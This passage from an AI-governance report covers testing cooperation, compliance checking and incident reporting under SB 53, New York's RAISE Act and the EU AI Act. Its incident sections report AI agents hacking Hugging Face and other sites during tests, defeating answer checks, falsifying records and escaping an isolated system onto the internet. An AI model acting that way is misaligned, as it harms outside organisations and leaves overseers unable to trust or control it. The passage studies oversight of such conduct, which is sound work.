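For hacking tests, the UK, the EU and Australia first agreed on a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped, and removing one of its tools made no significant difference. More randomness in the output made one of the two models perform worse. The choice of benchmark mattered most. These results are more encouraging than the pilot's because they suggest that testers who start from the same set-up can tolerate some small differences. Testers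 still need to repeat their tests, because on 45 of 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The network drew on these lessons in the guidance it issued in July 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep logs. Members had already agreed that testers should state their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. But the institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported no agreement on how flexible a template for test reports should be. A fairly strict template would help foreign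 regulators find the prompts, limits and scoring rules without asking the tester.

### How mutual recognition works in aviation

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another country's tests or approvals instead of repeating them. Aviation regulators have done this for decades. When Boeing designs a new airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the design and certifies it. The EU's aviation agency then validates that certificate under a US-EU agreement, concentrating on new features and on points where European rules differ. The FAA validates European certificates for Airbus airliners in the same way.

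The agreement works because the two sides have similar safety rules, check each other's competence and can refuse a design that worries them. Medical device regulators share less. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run a programme in which one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can serve all five, but each decides for itself whether to allow a device on its market.

AI lacks most of what these arrangements depend on:

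- **Accredited laboratories.** A foreign regulator needs some assurance that a laboratory is competent and independent. Only a few government institutes and private groups can test frontier models well.
- **Stable test methods.** An aircraft part can face much the same fatigue test for years. AI benchmarks and models can both change within months.
- **Agreed acceptance levels.** Aviation authorities share a limit on catastrophic failures, but no two governments have agreed how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice.

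Article 39 of the AI Act lets assessment bodies in another country do the work of European ones if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet equivalent requirements. This would not help the maker of the CV ranker much, because the ranker does not need to be assessed by an outside body.

Sharing audits, as the medical device regulators do, seems a more realistic start than sharing approvals. Auditors could check once whether a developer keeps proper records, controls changes to its models and reports incidents. Each country could then decide which models to allow. Like ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a clean audit would not show that the models themselves were safe.

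### Reasons to keep some tests local

The correct response to a test prompt can depend on the country. One prompt in the ten-language exercise tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired there, so the request was lawful. A single international answer key would have marked a correct answer as a violation. Countries also disagree about insults to religion, political speech and what a model may tell a teenager, and the designers of a common test would have to choose between these positions.

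Another reason is that a shared mistake spreads. Suppose three countries test a model independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. The chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 per cent. If they all rely on one test, the chance is 20 per cent. In practice, separate tests would do less well than the first figure suggests, because many testers use the same public benchmarks and similar AI judges. If every country had used the judge from the ten-language exercise without human reviewers, they would all have accepted harmful answers that began with a warning.

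In aviation, reliance on another country's certification has failed. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and other regulators largely relied on its work. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. European regulators reviewed the design themselves before they let it fly again. They kept mutual recognition but began to examine American certifications more closely.

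Repeating every test in every country would be wasteful, and each extra tester with access to a dangerous model adds a security risk. Countries could reasonably share tests of capability and repeat tests of safeguards. A model's ability to break into a network is much the same in Nairobi and Seoul, so one careful test, with a second team checking the transcripts, could serve many countries. Whether the model refuses a request may depend on the language used, so people who speak that language have to check its refusals.

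### Talks on a global agreement

The network could grow into a consortium that runs shared capability tests, but its members do not all want the same things from it. In February 2026, NIST called the network's views on evaluation a "preliminary consensus" and said that its AI centre, CAISI, would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions (NIST, 2026). The network also has no power to approve models, and China, which makes the best open-weight models, is not a member.

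Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support it. They also want the EU to be able to independently check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot impose binding rules on them. A similar body for AI could compare test results and recommend common methods, but governments would still have to decide whether to accept them.

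Uuk cites a November Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argued that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. European officials had failed to persuade President Trump, but hoped that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress would improve their chances. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but warned that it would take time.

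Congress can do only part of this. It could pay for more joint testing or let American agencies accept foreign results, but the president negotiates treaties, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

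## Who verifies compliance

A company that sells a CV ranker would like to say that it complies with the law, whether or not it does. Buyers, rejected applicants and courts therefore have good reason to ask who checked. There are four main arrangements:

| | Self-assessment | Paid auditor | Licensed private regulator | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The provider | The company under audit | The company, which has to buy the service | Mostly taxpayers |
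| Access | Complete | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Whatever the licence and contract provide, possibly including live data | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| What the checker may conclude | That its own system complies | That the company meets or fails stated criteria | That the company follows or breaks the regulator's rules | That the company has or has not broken the law |
| What follows a failure | The provider fixes the problem or keeps quiet | No certificate, or a critical report | Orders and fines under the contract | Orders, fines or removal from the market |

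Some checks fit none of these columns. An unpaid checker can be as dependent on a company as a paid one, because it needs the company to grant access. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

### When a provider may check itself

The AI Act relies on self-assessment for most high-risk systems. Article 43 decides who carries out the conformity assessment, and *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an online guide, sets out the routes:

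| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | An outside body, under the law for that product |

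A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national government has approved to assess products. The provider pays it and, as *Article 43 conformity assessment* confirms, may choose any notified body. However, if a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority carries out the assessment. These are the 2024 rules, and the European Commission's *Article 43* page notes that the Digital Omnibus has since amended them.

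In its self-assessment, the provider of the CV ranker compares its quality management system with the law, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it designed and monitors the tool as the documentation describes. When a notified body assesses a system instead, it can also examine the training and test data, and can ask for the model itself if everything else proves insufficient. The provider cannot lawfully sell that system without the notified body's certificate.

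The only harmonised standard for the AI Act so far covers quality management, and the others are delayed. If the duties applied today, a notified body would therefore have to check a shop's system for reading customers' emotions. Once the missing standards appear, the provider could check the same system itself, presumably because a detailed standard leaves less to judgement. A provider can still run a detailed test carelessly, or run it five times and keep the best result.

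Self-assessment works only if providers expect somebody to look at it later. A provider that cared only about money would compare the cost of compliance with

expected fine = probability that an authority finds the breach × fine

Suppose proper bias testing costs €300,000 and authorities find 1 in 100 breaches. If the fine were €15 million, the most a small provider could face for most breaches, the expected fine would be €150,000, so skipping the tests would be cheaper. Authorities would have to find at least 2 in 100 breaches for the expected fine to match the cost of testing. Providers also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, but few fines reach the maximum.

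National authorities do most of the work of checking compliance, and many countries have been slow to set them up. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance. The deadline was August 2025. The postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 gives the other states more time to name theirs.

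### The AI Office

The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. Providers have had duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. The European Commission describes holding technical dialogues with providers during that year to improve how they assessed and reduced risks. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had four main powers:

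1. **Information requests (Article 91).** It can demand documents and answers from a provider.
2. **Model evaluations (Article 92).** It can test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through a programming interface or to the source code.
3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** It can require a provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
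4. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler says the requests are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests, and that they are a change from a very cooperative approach. His firm represents providers, so he has seen the process from their side.

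Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

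These are mostly questions about a company's procedures, and the company answers them first. But a formal request makes a vague answer riskier. Euractiv explains that if a provider does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer. The Commission can also fine a provider for a false answer. The replies give the Commission a written account to compare with a later evaluation or incident.

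In September, after the attack on Hugging Face and similar cases, a Commission spokesman said that AI providers needed to get their models under control and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests, asking for more detail on how their agents had broken into other organisations during tests and whether any of the victims were in the EU.

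Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any such case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned this in October. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if the model was already on the EU market when it attacked someone. If the exemption covers the tests, the AI Office's powers are strongest after a model's release and much weaker at the stage when these attacks happened.

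The EU AI Office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. As a rough guide to the workload, METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 0.6 of one person's working year, to examine one question at one company. At that rate, examining four risks at each of ten providers twice a year would take 80 reviews, or roughly 49 people working full time. The office would need more staff to run its own tests, handle complaints and fight companies in court.

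### The American testing centre

The closest American counterpart is the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, when it was the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. A developer may decline to take part, and a bad result has no automatic legal consequence. Even for hacking, the NSA, not CAISI, decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409.

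In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISSI had also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why.

The centre was already weak. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, was also running the centre. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI was among those asking for more money and support for it.

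A month before AP's story, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information of a more formal plan. Under the plan, three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

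Both accounts rest on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions. Some people told AP that the change could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Neither outcome has been shown, but without published results, such interference is hard to rule out. If CAISI published its tests, outsiders could compare them with those of SecureBio or the UK's AI Security Institute and ask about any differences.

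*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or $7.5 million for a violation lasting 30 days. The bill would give American officials an enforcement power they now lack, though a board in the same department as CAISSI could come under the same pressure from the White House.

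### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of checks on frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
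2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers are sensible, and banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. They also resemble the four roles in the EU's code of practice, so a company that has signed both can reuse much of the same structure. The board committee may be the most useful part, because a director who has read an auditor's warning cannot later claim ignorance, and an engineer whose manager ignores a problem can take it to the committee.

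However, the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. AP noted in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code, signed the accord, perhaps partly because the accord has no penalties.

An audit of controls has the same limitation as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If a company's policy is to stop a test within an hour of an agent breaking out, an auditor could confirm that the alarm works and that someone is always on duty, but the company alone would have decided that an hour is fast enough.

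The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. To write them into law, legislators would have to decide who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the report.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a more ambitious role for private checkers. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI in detail and cannot easily hire the people who have it. Standards bodies have more expertise, but nobody elected them to decide questions such as how much bias is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark would therefore split the job:

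1. The government fixes an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Every firm in the market must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator sets detailed rules for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations.
5. The government measures the results among each regulator's clients, and can suspend or revoke its licence.

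A private regulator would have far more power than an auditor. For self-driving cars, it might collect data from its clients' vehicles, use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, and require changes to the software. Regulators would compete on price and convenience, but the government would hold them all to the same required outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit would draw investment into better ways of checking AI, much as it does into AI itself.

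They also see a way around the difficulty of agreeing on international rules. In their example, seven firms regulate facial recognition. Some check the training data, some test the finished product, and one uses panels of people. Country A licenses all seven. Country B distrusts the panels, and Country C distrusts checks on training data alone. A company that chose a regulator licensed in all three countries could sell in all three, although each country might still set its own targets. The countries would not need a treaty as long as each separately decided to trust the same regulator.

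### Would firms choose the laxest regulator?

The obvious danger is that firms would prefer the least demanding regulator. Suppose two regulators each charge a client €1 million a year. Following the strict regulator's rules costs the client another €4 million a year, while following the lax one's costs another €1 million. Every client then saves €3 million a year by choosing the lax regulator.

The lax regulator gains business but risks its licence. If being lax brings in five more clients, the regulator earns an extra €5 million a year in fees. If losing the licence would cost it €20 million in future profits, being lax is profitable unless the government has more than a 1 in 4 chance each year of catching it (5 ÷ 20 = 0.25).

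Hadfield and Clark propose several safeguards against this danger. Governments would audit results and punish regulators that cut corners. Competition law, and perhaps limits on market share, would stop one regulator from dominating. Regulators would have a reason to report rivals that cheated to win clients. Oversight would also be easier, since governments could watch 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

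Some of these safeguards conflict. Hadfield and Clark want firms to be able to switch regulators easily, so that regulators have to compete, but this also helps a firm leave a regulator that has just found a problem. A government could require the firm to give its reasons for leaving, and could let the old regulator warn the new one.

The most important safeguard, measuring results, depends on how often harm occurs. A government could count crashes among a regulator's self-driving cars and see within months that something was wrong. Now suppose that one regulator's rules allow a catastrophe once in 100 years on average, and a laxer one's allow it once in 20. The chances of ten years without a catastrophe are

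strict: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

lax: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The lax regulator would probably have a perfect record after a decade. To tell the two regulators apart sooner, the government would have to examine their methods, which requires the expertise it was hoping to buy.

Hadfield and Clark accept that a competitive market of regulators will not suit every case, and that two or three companies are too few to support one. This makes their proposal a better fit for hiring tools than for frontier models, since hiring tools have many sellers and produce results that a government can count. Both had ties to frontier developers, Hadfield as an adviser to OpenAI and Clark as a founder of Anthropic, but the proposal would not obviously favour either company.

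### The record of credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies show how a market of private checkers can go wrong. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to pay, and financial rules in many countries relied on those grades. Bond sellers chose and paid the agencies. Before the financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to large numbers of securities built from risky American mortgages. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top grade in 2006.

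Hadfield and Clark cite credit rating agencies as a warning about lax oversight. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors, and the government did not formally supervise them. In 2006 Congress required them to register with the financial regulator, but it barred the regulator from interfering in their methods. Under regulatory markets, a government would instead check private regulators' results and could revoke their licences.

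That difference would have helped only if the government had acted in time. Mortgage securities looked safe while house prices were rising, so an official who measured defaults in 2005 would have found little wrong. Hadfield and Clark also cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, and blame underfunded oversight by the FAA. Under their proposal, the fees that firms pay to private regulators would cover part of the cost of checking compliance, but the government would still have to pay to supervise those regulators.

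Changing how auditors are paid can make them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment there, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

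A government could do the same for AI by charging companies a levy and assigning the auditors itself. A firm could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with its business. But this would also remove much of the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to drive innovation, unless the government gave more work to the auditors whose findings held up best. AI audits would also be harder to check, because a second team can repeat a measurement of smoke more easily than a judgement about whether a frontier model is safe.

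### A version in California

SB 813, a 2025 California bill, took up part of the idea. As first written, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. The Dynamic Governance Model, another American proposal, also relies on a market for audits.

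SB 813 replaced Hadfield and Clark's requirement that developers buy oversight from private regulators with a reward for getting certified. Developers would accept this more readily, but it gives them even more reason to choose a lenient certifier, because a certificate would protect them in court as well as satisfy their customers. If the certifier missed a danger, the injured person might have had nobody to sue.

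## How regulators learn about risks after release

Audits and pre-release tests can cover only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. Regulators who plan to adapt their rules also need a steady supply of evidence from models in use, or they would be revising by guesswork. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents such evidence as a way to ease a problem much like the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators risk acting too early or too late.

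The evidence can come from six sources:

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' disclosures | Internal tests, safeguards and plans | The developer chooses what to emphasise |
| Incident reports | How real failures happened | They cover only failures that somebody notices and the law counts |
| Whistleblowers | Problems that managers would rather hide | Employees risk their careers |
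| User complaints | Harm to individuals | People often cannot tell that an AI system harmed them |
| Monitoring of deployed systems | Patterns across many uses | The provider usually holds the data |
| Independent research | Flaws that the developer missed or left out | Researchers may have little access |

Several jurisdictions already required AI incident reports in 2026, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public learned of that year's AI break-ins from other sources. These were independent researchers, government testers, the companies that AI agents had hacked, and AI companies that voluntarily disclosed them.

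### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer and colleagues explain that under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, government bodies check the claims, and legislators use the results to write better laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

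The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches:

- using national, international and industry standards
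- setting capability thresholds and testing for them
- choosing safeguards, and reviewing them before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
- using outside assessors
- protecting unreleased weights from theft
- finding and responding to safety incidents
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight
- governing all of this internally and keeping the framework up to date

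An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. But a company must follow the framework it publishes and can be fined if it does not. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. For example, failing to run a monthly outside test breaks the law only if the company had committed to monthly tests.

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did in February, if it explained why.

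Every covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

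The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause on fines does not mention them.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

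California's AI whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models and notices agents passing each other secret messages might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law.

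### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or removes a model's weights without authorisation, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
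4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also send reports, but the office does not have to review them.

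One gap in the wording is that if spies copied a frontier model's weights and kept them for later, the theft would not be reportable, even though nobody could recall the copy. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, also based on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's size thresholds and its four kinds of incident, but requires more detail and sets a shorter deadline. It also creates a dedicated office, funded by developers, that will publish yearly reports from 2028.

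| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of safety measures | The developer's "approach" | "In detail" | A detailed framework and a report on each model, under the code of practice |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the code |
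| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's shorter deadline would help in an emergency, but it doesn't apply to incidents outside the definition. Developers have no comparable federal reporting duty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the federal approach as self-regulatory.

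### Monitoring and incident duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. Providers must write a plan for this. Deployers also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents.

The provider can notice patterns that no single customer would. Suppose a CV ranker shortlists 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of equally qualified women. An employer with 20 such women among its applicants would see about 4 shortlisted instead of 6, which could easily be chance. A provider with 50 such employers as customers would see about 200 shortlisted instead of 300, too large a gap to be chance. Few of the rejected women would have reason to complain, because none of them could see the others' results.

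A serious incident under the Act is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination by the CV ranker can therefore count as a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, but 10 days for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure. For stand-alone high-risk systems, these reporting duties start in December 2027, along with the other duties.

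Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

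### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the public about the attack although no disclosure rule required it to. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases days later. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the local news site Mission Local.

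Most of the definition plainly did not apply, since there were no known deaths or injuries. The clause on deception may apply, because METR found that agents had tried to defeat a check on their answers and had sometimes falsified records. The law excludes only tests designed to bring out deception against the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exclusion does not cover its evaluation, although KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, says it expressly does. The state could still reasonably conclude that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. But the wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and the company is the first to interpret it.

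According to GovAI's summary, which gives no date, OpenAI notified European authorities. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These are sensible questions, but under a good reporting system the Commission would already have known the number of incidents. GovAI also objects that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another.

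In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that case or the ones at Anthropic and Meta either. By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reported dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

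### SB 53's first year

Under SB 53, developers have published safety frameworks and risk summaries on their websites, but much of the other information produced under the law is still secret. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incident reports, and the attorney general must produce a similar one on whistleblowers. KQED says nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it.

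Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California still needs a stronger system of evaluators and assessors, enough information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. They consider some early choices especially important, such as how much detail frameworks must contain and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. Contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so the authors know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

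ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a harsher criticism of the "verify" half of the slogan. It points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face case supports this, since METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access.

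SB 53's yearly review might not cover the part of the law that failed, because the definition of a critical safety incident is not one of those it must consider. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

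### Redrawing the definition

OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face and, because of the word "could", some failed attempts. It would not cover a model that only escaped its developer's own controls. In April, for example, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. According to KQED, the model did so and then found a way onto the wider internet.

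GovAI would go further than OpenAI and require reports of near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it. In November, California's government also recommended broader incident reporting.

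With a wider definition, officials could receive so many minor reports that they miss an important one. A large developer may run millions of agent tasks a day, and it might have to report every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file. Regulators could require individual reports when a model gets past a security barrier or reaches an outside system, and only monthly totals for attempts that the first barrier stopped.

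Even a perfect definition of frontier models would leave out smaller ones. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a June demonstration at the University of Toronto of a computer worm that was powered by AI models anyone can download and changed its strategy as it spread between devices. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below its threshold, and the developer of a downloaded model may never learn what it did. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting, so that victims and researchers who see the damage can report it themselves.

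### Counting what nobody reports

Companies do not have to hide anything for incidents to go unreported. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face case, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The number of reports depends on several things at once:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share that meets the definition × share reported

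Suppose there are 100 incidents in a year. If developers notice 60 per cent of them, half of those meet the definition, and developers report 80 per cent of the ones that do, the regulator receives 24 reports. If developers improve their monitoring and notice 90 per cent, it receives 36. Reports have risen by 50 per cent, which a newspaper might describe as a rise in AI incidents, although the number of incidents has not changed.

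Epidemiologists have a similar problem with undiagnosed disease, and sometimes estimate the hidden cases by comparing two lists:

estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both

If developers reported 24 incidents, independent researchers found 20, and 8 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 24 × 20 ÷ 8 = 60. The lists contain 36 different incidents, so about 24 would be missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Dramatic incidents would probably be on both, which would make the estimate too low. A regulator could still use the estimate as a rough check, provided someone independent compiled a second list.

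### CENTRY: updating an estimate of hidden risk

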